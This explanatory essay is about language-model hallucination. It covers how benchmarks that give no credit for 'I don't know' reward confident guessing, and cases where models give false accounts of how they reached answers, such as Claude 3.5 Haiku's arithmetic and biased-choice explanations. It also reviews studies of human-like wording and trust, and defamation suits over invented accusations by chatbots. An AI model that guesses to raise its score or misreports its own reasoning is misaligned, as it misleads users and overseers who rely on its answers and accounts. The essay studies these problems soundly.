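Marín gives a third definition, by which an answer is a confabulation if it lies outside the range of plausible answers to the question, for instance because it names an institution that doesn't exist. "Sydney" would not be a confabulation by this definition, however often the model repeated it.

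A reader may apply one group's remedy to another group's errors. Someone who reads that semantic entropy detects confabulations, but takes the word in Kim's sense, will expect it to detect the error when a model outputs "Tanzania" every time. Kim and colleagues found that signals from repeated answers were most useful for correcting semantic illusions, and that signals from a model's activations were better for detecting confabulations. "Unstable error" and "persistent error" would be clearer terms than "confabulation" because they describe the test result without assuming a cause.

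### Why guessing pays

A missing fact explains why a model can't give the right birthday, but not why it guesses instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues think models guess because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while declining has none.

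They propose telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering pays only if the chance of being right is above the threshold. For an answer that has a 60% chance of being right:

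| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so any guess with some chance of being right beats declining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty and one gave a little.

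*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the effect. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

They also tried a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether the two answers were consistent, and declined if they weren't. This is how the scores changed:

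| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | The same score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when the instructions stated a penalty for wrong answers. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject the check. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

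This shows that common tests reward guessing, but it is weaker evidence that models guess because of the tests. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, says that evaluations contribute to hallucinations indirectly, through developers who use the scores to decide what to train and release. Measuring this influence would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them.

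Human raters may also contribute to false output. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their preferences can get a higher reward by inventing an answer than by admitting ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such training reduces some false output, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The training probably has both effects, since raters can recognise a familiar myth more easily than a wrong birthday.

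A model that can search the web has to guess on fewer questions. But some searches find nothing, and a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing in those cases.

### False explanations of an answer

A model can also give a right answer and a false account of how it got there. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of signals estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

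Training text contains many descriptions of how people add and hardly any of how this model does, so a description of the human method was a likely continuation. One could see the model's false explanation as a special case of a missing fact. People who explain why they chose one of several identical shirts are in a similar position.

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer by changing something the explanation leaves out. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by giving models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. This shows that an explanation is incomplete, but not what produced the answer.

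Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can be more informative, because the answer may depend on it. When DeepSeek-R1 spells out a word to count its letters, the spelling probably helps it reach its answer. A researcher can check this by altering the written steps and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Terms, tests and remedies

The terms in this table name the cause of an error without implying perception, memory or intention. They are meant for cases where someone has tested for the cause, and "false" or "unsupported" is enough until then.

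| Cause | Term | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact was absent or rare in training | Missing fact | No rewording, setting or probe brings out the right answer | Supply the fact, or decline |
| The training text was wrong | Inherited error | The same wrong answer keeps coming up and is common in print | Correct the sources or retrain |
| The model is badly suited to the task | Computation error | Working step by step or using a tool gives the right answer | Use that method from the start |
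| The model encodes the fact but doesn't produce it | Recall failure | Rewordings bring out the right answer more often than guessing would | Reword, or reason before answering |
| The question assumes something false | Accepted false premise | The model rejects the premise when asked about it separately | Check premises before answering |
| The answer ignores or alters a document | Source departure | No passage supports the claim | Require a passage for each claim |
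| The software drew an unlikely token | Decoding error | The error goes away when the software picks the most probable token | Lower the temperature |
| Training and grading reward guessing | Unflagged guess | The system declines when the instructions state a penalty for errors | Give credit for declining |
| The model misreports how it reached an answer | False self-explanation | Changing something the explanation omits changes the answer | Check the answer independently |

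In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. It answered that the title was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and that he completed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and he completed it there in 2001.

Some causes are easy to rule out. Kalai did write a dissertation, so the question had no false premise. There was no document to depart from, and presumably nobody had ever printed the wrong title for the model to copy. To go further, one would have to repeat the question. Suppose that ten rewordings produced seven different titles, all wrong, and that the most probable answer was wrong too. That would count against a decoding error and a recall failure, and point to a missing fact. If GPT-4o then declined once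 the instructions mentioned a penalty, its answer was also an unflagged guess. (These results are imagined.)

"Missing fact" may still be too simple a term. GPT-4o got the university right and the year nearly right, so it had apparently stored something about Kalai. Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out that publications tend to be listed in many places, such as personal web pages, CVs and other people's references. Titles should therefore seldom be facts that occur only once, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store exact titles, which would make the invented titles closer to computation errors. In either case, the remedy is to look the title up in a catalogue.

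Several causes can apply to the same answer. A missing fact and an unflagged guess will usually occur together, since the missing fact explains why the model couldn't give the right title and the guess explains why it gave one anyway. Supplying the fact fixes one answer, while changing the rewards could affect every question where the model has too little information.

The test for a missing fact is the weakest in the table because it depends on failing to find something. Kim and colleagues note that no number of failed rewordings can prove that the model doesn't encode the fact, because the next one might produce the right answer. Someone who has only the model's printed answers should report how many rewordings they tried and that the error persisted.

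## What these words do to people's expectations of truth and error

Suppose Alice reads in a newspaper that BOT "knows" African geography. She could take this to mean only that its answers are usually right, or she could also expect it to recognize its limits. People who know a subject can usually tell when a question is beyond them, and most will admit it. If Alice expects the same of BOT, she will treat a confident answer as a sign that BOT has the facts, and she won't check a map. Shanahan's warning about words like "believes" is about mistakes of this kind.

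Freire and colleagues suggest that grammar contributes to these expectations. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb puts ChatGPT in the role of a speaker, and readers may then expect of it what they expect of speakers. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, list critics' claims that people then trust the system too much and rely on it when they shouldn't. The critics also think people assume it can do things nobody has seen it do, such as make good ethical judgements because it is good at finding patterns.

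For all this to happen, the word has to change what people think the system is like, that change has to affect what they expect of its answers, and those expectations have to affect whether they check the answers. Most experiments have looked only at the earlier steps.

### Two versions of the same articles

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of anthropomorphic language, which attributes human capacities or characteristics to something that isn't human. They took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, and edited each into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

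The participants were Americans whose main language was English. Each answered a survey, read seven or eight pages, passed a comprehension test and answered a second survey. A fifth group read unedited articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, so that Hou and colleagues could check whether one sitting was enough to change anyone's mind. The table shows the average change on two of the questions, both on five-point scales:

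| Text | Participants | View of AI's effect on society | Confidence in safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Warnings about AI | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 |

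There were 13 measures. Three came from participants' rankings of the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms. Others covered the risk of losing control of AI and whether it would replace doctors, teachers, experts and human company.

An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't show that there isn't one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

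BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) ÷ P(data | some effect)

Someone who initially thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely should, after getting a BF₀₁ of 4, think "no effect" is four times as likely as "some effect". BF₁₀ is the reciprocal of BF₀₁. Hou and colleagues treat values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive and values above 10 as strong evidence.

With the two technologies combined, the comparison between human-like and plain wording gave Bayes factors in favour of no effect (BF₀₁) between 3.82 and 9.17 for 12 of the 13 measures. For the measure about AI's effect on society, BF₀₁ was 8.21, which would take someone from even odds to 89% confidence that the wording made no difference. The result for whether AI will match human teachers was inconclusive, at 1.78. The evidence was weaker for language models alone, where it favoured no effect on seven measures and was inconclusive on six.

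The warnings changed participants' views within a single session. The Bayes factor (BF₁₀) for a change was 147,324 for views on AI's effect on society and 36.87 for views on safety testing. The difference in wording did not cause these changes.

This check is limited because only those two measures showed clear evidence that the warnings changed answers. The evidence favoured no change on three others and was inconclusive on eight. The measure of losing control is also hard to interpret by itself. Agreement fell by 0.29 to 0.75 points in all four main groups, probably because the second survey used stronger statements, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI. The two wordings can still be compared fairly, since everyone answered the same questions.

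Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a picture of someone chatting with a chatbot, and used a language model to count the anthropomorphic phrases. People who had read the human-like text about language models didn't increase their use of such phrases any more than those who had read the plain text (BF₀₁ was about 18). Those who had read the warnings used more such phrases than before. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the BF₁₀ was only 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

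The experiment is good evidence of people's general opinions of AI, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat a particular answer, because no question was about whether participants would believe what a chatbot told them. The closest questions were one on whether testing can prevent false statements and some on who is responsible when, for example, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours.

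### Two products, one described in human terms

Inie and colleagues asked more directly about trust. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote two short descriptions of each product. One description applied human terms to the product, such as "know", "choose", "tell" or "neurons", and the other avoided them. Each of the 954 participants saw one product in each pair described in human terms and the other in plain terms. They then answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which they thought would give its users better output.

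On average, human-like descriptions didn't make people expect noticeably better answers. People chose the products described that way in 51% of choices about their own use and 51% of choices about better output. Neither figure is significantly above the half we would expect if the wording didn't increase trust. The second question matters more here because Inie and colleagues explained "better" as, for instance, more correct or more helpful.

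The average conceals some differences between products. These are the shares of people who chose the first product in a pair for their own use, calculated from the published counts for both rounds of the study:

| Choice | First product in human terms, second in plain terms | First product in plain terms, second in human terms |
|---|---|---|
| re-Commender over IntelliTrade (recommendations) | 70% | 58% |
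| MonAI Maker over Cameron (personal assistants) | 66% | 55% |
| AquaSentinel over AI Scan Guards (drones) | 44% | 51% |
| Judy over JurisDecide (legal advice) | 47% | 50% |

In the first two rows, human-like wording seems to have helped recommendation systems and personal assistants. Inie and colleagues changed the type of human-like wording between rounds, and these products still did better with it. The drones seemed to do worse with human-like wording, but only in the first round.

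They also report that people preferred the plain description of Judy but the human-like one of JurisDecide. This seems to be because more people saw the plain Judy beside the human-like JurisDecide (346) than saw the reverse (274), so both of those descriptions collected more choices. Judy's share of the choices hardly depended on the wording. With eight pairs, two questions and two rounds, a few differences are also likely to appear by chance, so the results for particular products are better treated as ideas to test in another study.

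Many participants said they had picked "the lesser of two evils". One preferred the recommendation system that dealt with hobbies because the other dealt with money. Since everyone had to pick a product, the results show which one people trusted more, but not how much they trusted either.

### "Trustworthy" and "reliable"

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked them about driving-assistance systems. The guidelines differed only in that word and its definition. Some philosophers think only "reliable" suits a machine, because trusting someone involves expecting goodwill from them.

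The label made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI or held it accountable in three imagined incidents, or to how confident they would feel using it. Nor did it significantly affect answers to six of eight general questions about such systems, including how competent they are. On the other two, people who had read about "trustworthy AI" agreed more that the systems care about our well-being (p = 0.003) and that learning to use them would be easy (p = 0.048). The result on ease of learning is weak, because about one test in twenty comes out below 0.05 by chance when there is no real effect, and there were eight questions.

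The wording of the guidelines for trustworthy AI may explain the first result, which fits what critics of anthropomorphic language predict. People had read in the guidelines that such a system "should care about ethical norms", and Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that this may have led them to say the systems cared. If so, people were repeating what they had read rather than drawing a conclusion from the label. Believing that the systems cared also didn't make people more willing to use one.

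### What these experiments leave open

By 2026 most people had used a chatbot or read about one many times, so a single session with a few articles may add too little to show the effect of years of headlines. Hou and colleagues say the effect may be too small for their sample to detect, or may build up over time, and that even a small effect could matter if it reached millions of people. All of this is possible, but researchers could say the same after any null result, and critics of anthropomorphic language need positive evidence of their own.

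A bigger gap is that neither Hou nor Inie measured whether people relied on a false answer. Inie and colleagues couldn't have, because the products in their study didn't exist. An experiment could measure this by telling one group that a chat system "knows" geography and another that it "produces likely text about" geography. Both groups would use it to answer the same questions, with maps available. If the system sometimes wrongly named Tanzania as Rwanda's southern neighbour, the experimenters could count how many people in each group accepted the answer without checking a map.

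Writers who prefer "confabulation" or "bullshit" to "hallucination" often argue that the usual word misleads people, but these three experiments didn't compare those words, so the claim that one of them makes the public more careful is still a guess. The same design could easily test this by telling different groups that a system sometimes "hallucinates", "confabulates" or "gives false answers", and measuring which group checks most often and catches the most errors.

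### What a system says about its own confidence

People who use a chat system mostly read the system's own words, and there is better evidence that this wording changes what they believe. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people answers from language models with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

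Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which they measured from its probabilities. The **calibration gap** is the difference between the two. If BOT gives "Burundi" a probability of 60% but prints three fluent sentences about the border that leave Alice 90% sure, the calibration gap for that answer is 30 points. The **discrimination gap** is how much better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than people's confidence does. Both gaps narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

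Expressions of doubt can also change what people do. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of the wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

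"I'm not sure" suggests that there is someone there to be unsure, yet it seems to have made people more careful, which complicates the case for removing all human-like language from chat systems. Perhaps it works because people have long experience of judging how far to trust a hesitant speaker. But it can help only if the system expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong, and models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to how likely they are to be wrong. People would soon learn to ignore "I'm not sure" if a system printed it before every answer, and a system that printed "I think" only before its correct answers would do harm by leading people to doubt them.

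### Showing people ten answers

A system could also reveal doubt without describing it, by showing several answers to the same question. The answers may differ from run to run, and a user who sees only one cannot tell. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 students and recent students one GPT-4 answer to a question, ten answers, or ten answers with the similarities highlighted in colour. They measured how much the participants trusted the model and how human it seemed to them.

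They found no significant differences, but with 19 people they could have detected only a very large effect. The interviews are more informative. One participant said they would be inclined to trust a single answer, but that conflicting answers meant the model "has no idea what it's talking about". But another thought the variety showed how knowledgeable the model was, and a third thought it made the model more like a person, since people also answer differently each time.

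Agreement between answers could also mislead people. After seeing the same main answer repeated, one participant said they wouldn't even check Google. That is reasonable if a model's errors vary from run to run, but not if it makes the same mistake every time. One question was a riddle about which of two girls has an elder brother. Both have a brother, but Keira is the oldest child in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers, so the answer is Clarissa. In one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira, though some later contradicted themselves, so someone who went with the majority would have got it wrong.

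### Walters v. OpenAI

Courts have also considered what people can expect of a chatbot's statements. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. According to the summary, the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation. ChatGPT had made up the accusation, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

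In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, a statement is defamatory in Georgia only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts about the plaintiff". She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have done so, for reasons specific to him:

- **Warnings from OpenAI:** he had seen repeated notices that ChatGPT sometimes gives false information.
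- **Warnings in the conversation:** according to AEI, a think tank that has followed the case, ChatGPT's replies stated that it couldn't open the link he had given it and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began.
- **What he already knew:** he was on the foundation's board and found the claim suspicious. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that within 90 minutes he knew it was false.

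Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. His lawyer argued that a careful company wouldn't release a system that makes up false statements about people. According to ABA Journal, Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent just because it knows it can make mistakes, and that OpenAI had taken extensive steps to warn users.

The ruling therefore doesn't show that nobody could take a chatbot's statement as fact. Someone who had never heard of Walters and saw no warning in the conversation would be in a different position from Riehl. The court was also deciding what a reader ought to conclude, but Steyvers and colleagues found that readers are in practice often too confident.

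### Later cases

A court in Munich took a much stricter view of warnings. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users could check the linked pages and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports the court's reply that readers' ability to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, partly because they made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The order is a temporary injunction, and Google is challenging it, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

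The two courts were considering different kinds of reader. Riehl had a long exchange with a chatbot about a document he could read for himself. Someone who searches for a company and sees "Yes" followed by a confidently worded paragraph alleging dubious practices has much less reason to suspect an error.

In July 2026 a Delaware court allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a lawsuit against Google, whose AI tools had allegedly accused him of rape, assault and other crimes. Google doesn't claim that the accusations are true. At this stage Delaware requires only that the facts Starbuck alleges be conceivable, so he could still lose.

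An allegation in Robby Starbuck's defamation lawsuit against Google shows how someone can treat a chatbot as a witness. Starbuck says Google's AI revealed that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). Google objected that he was asking the court to believe this one statement from a system he accuses of constantly getting things wrong. The court replied that it couldn't assume at this stage that the AI never told the truth.

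The subtitle of Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) refers to a chatbot that "allegedly rats out its maker". An employee who informs on a company is worth listening to because she saw what it did. A language model has no such access to its past conversations with other people. Unless Google's system could look up usage records, 2,843,917 is the kind of plausible-looking number that models often make up. Calling the output a revelation or an admission makes it sound like evidence, so this may be a case where the words have the effect critics fear. It is only one case, though, and Starbuck had an obvious interest in believing the number.

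### Advice on wording

In 2023 the Associated Press advised journalists to avoid attributing human characteristics to AI tools or calling them "he" or "she". Researchers have made similar proposals. Inie and colleagues prefer "probabilistic automation" to "AI", and think naming the task a system automates makes discussions clearer. Freire and colleagues recommend descriptions that specify which capacities a system has shown.

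Hou and colleagues give two rules for rewriting a sentence. They wrote them to prepare their texts, but a writer or editor could use them too:

| Rule | Human-like wording | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Change the verb | The model thinks about the problem | The model processes the problem |
| Make the system a tool | AI is crafting content | People are using AI to craft content |

The second rule can add information if the writer says who is using the system. "The city used a chatbot to answer questions about permits" shows readers whom to complain to, unlike "the chatbot answered questions about permits". The first rule often adds nothing, since writing that a model "processes" a problem instead of "thinks" about it doesn't help readers decide whether to believe the result.

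The experiments give little reason to expect that following either rule will make readers noticeably more careful, or that it will do harm. Dorsch and Deroy, for example, found no disadvantage in using "reliable" instead of "trustworthy". A writer who avoids "knows" because it claims more than the evidence supports has a good reason, but can't assume that doing so protects readers from false answers.

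Information did change people's minds, such as the warnings about AI or an expression of doubt attached to a particular answer. A journalist who has tested BOT would therefore do better to report what happened than to search for a neutral verb. For example, Alice might read that "BOT named the right southern neighbour for 43 of 50 countries, and sounded just as sure about the other seven" (an invented result). She would learn how often to expect an error and that BOT's tone won't help her spot it, whether the sentence began "BOT named" or "BOT knew".

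Banning human-like wording in chat systems could make things worse if it removed "I'm not sure". Designers would do better to test each phrase on users, with some false answers among the true ones, and keep the phrases that help users tell true from false. A general notice that the system can make mistakes may help protect a company in court, as it did in Georgia, but it gives Alice the same warning about "Burundi" as about "Tanzania".
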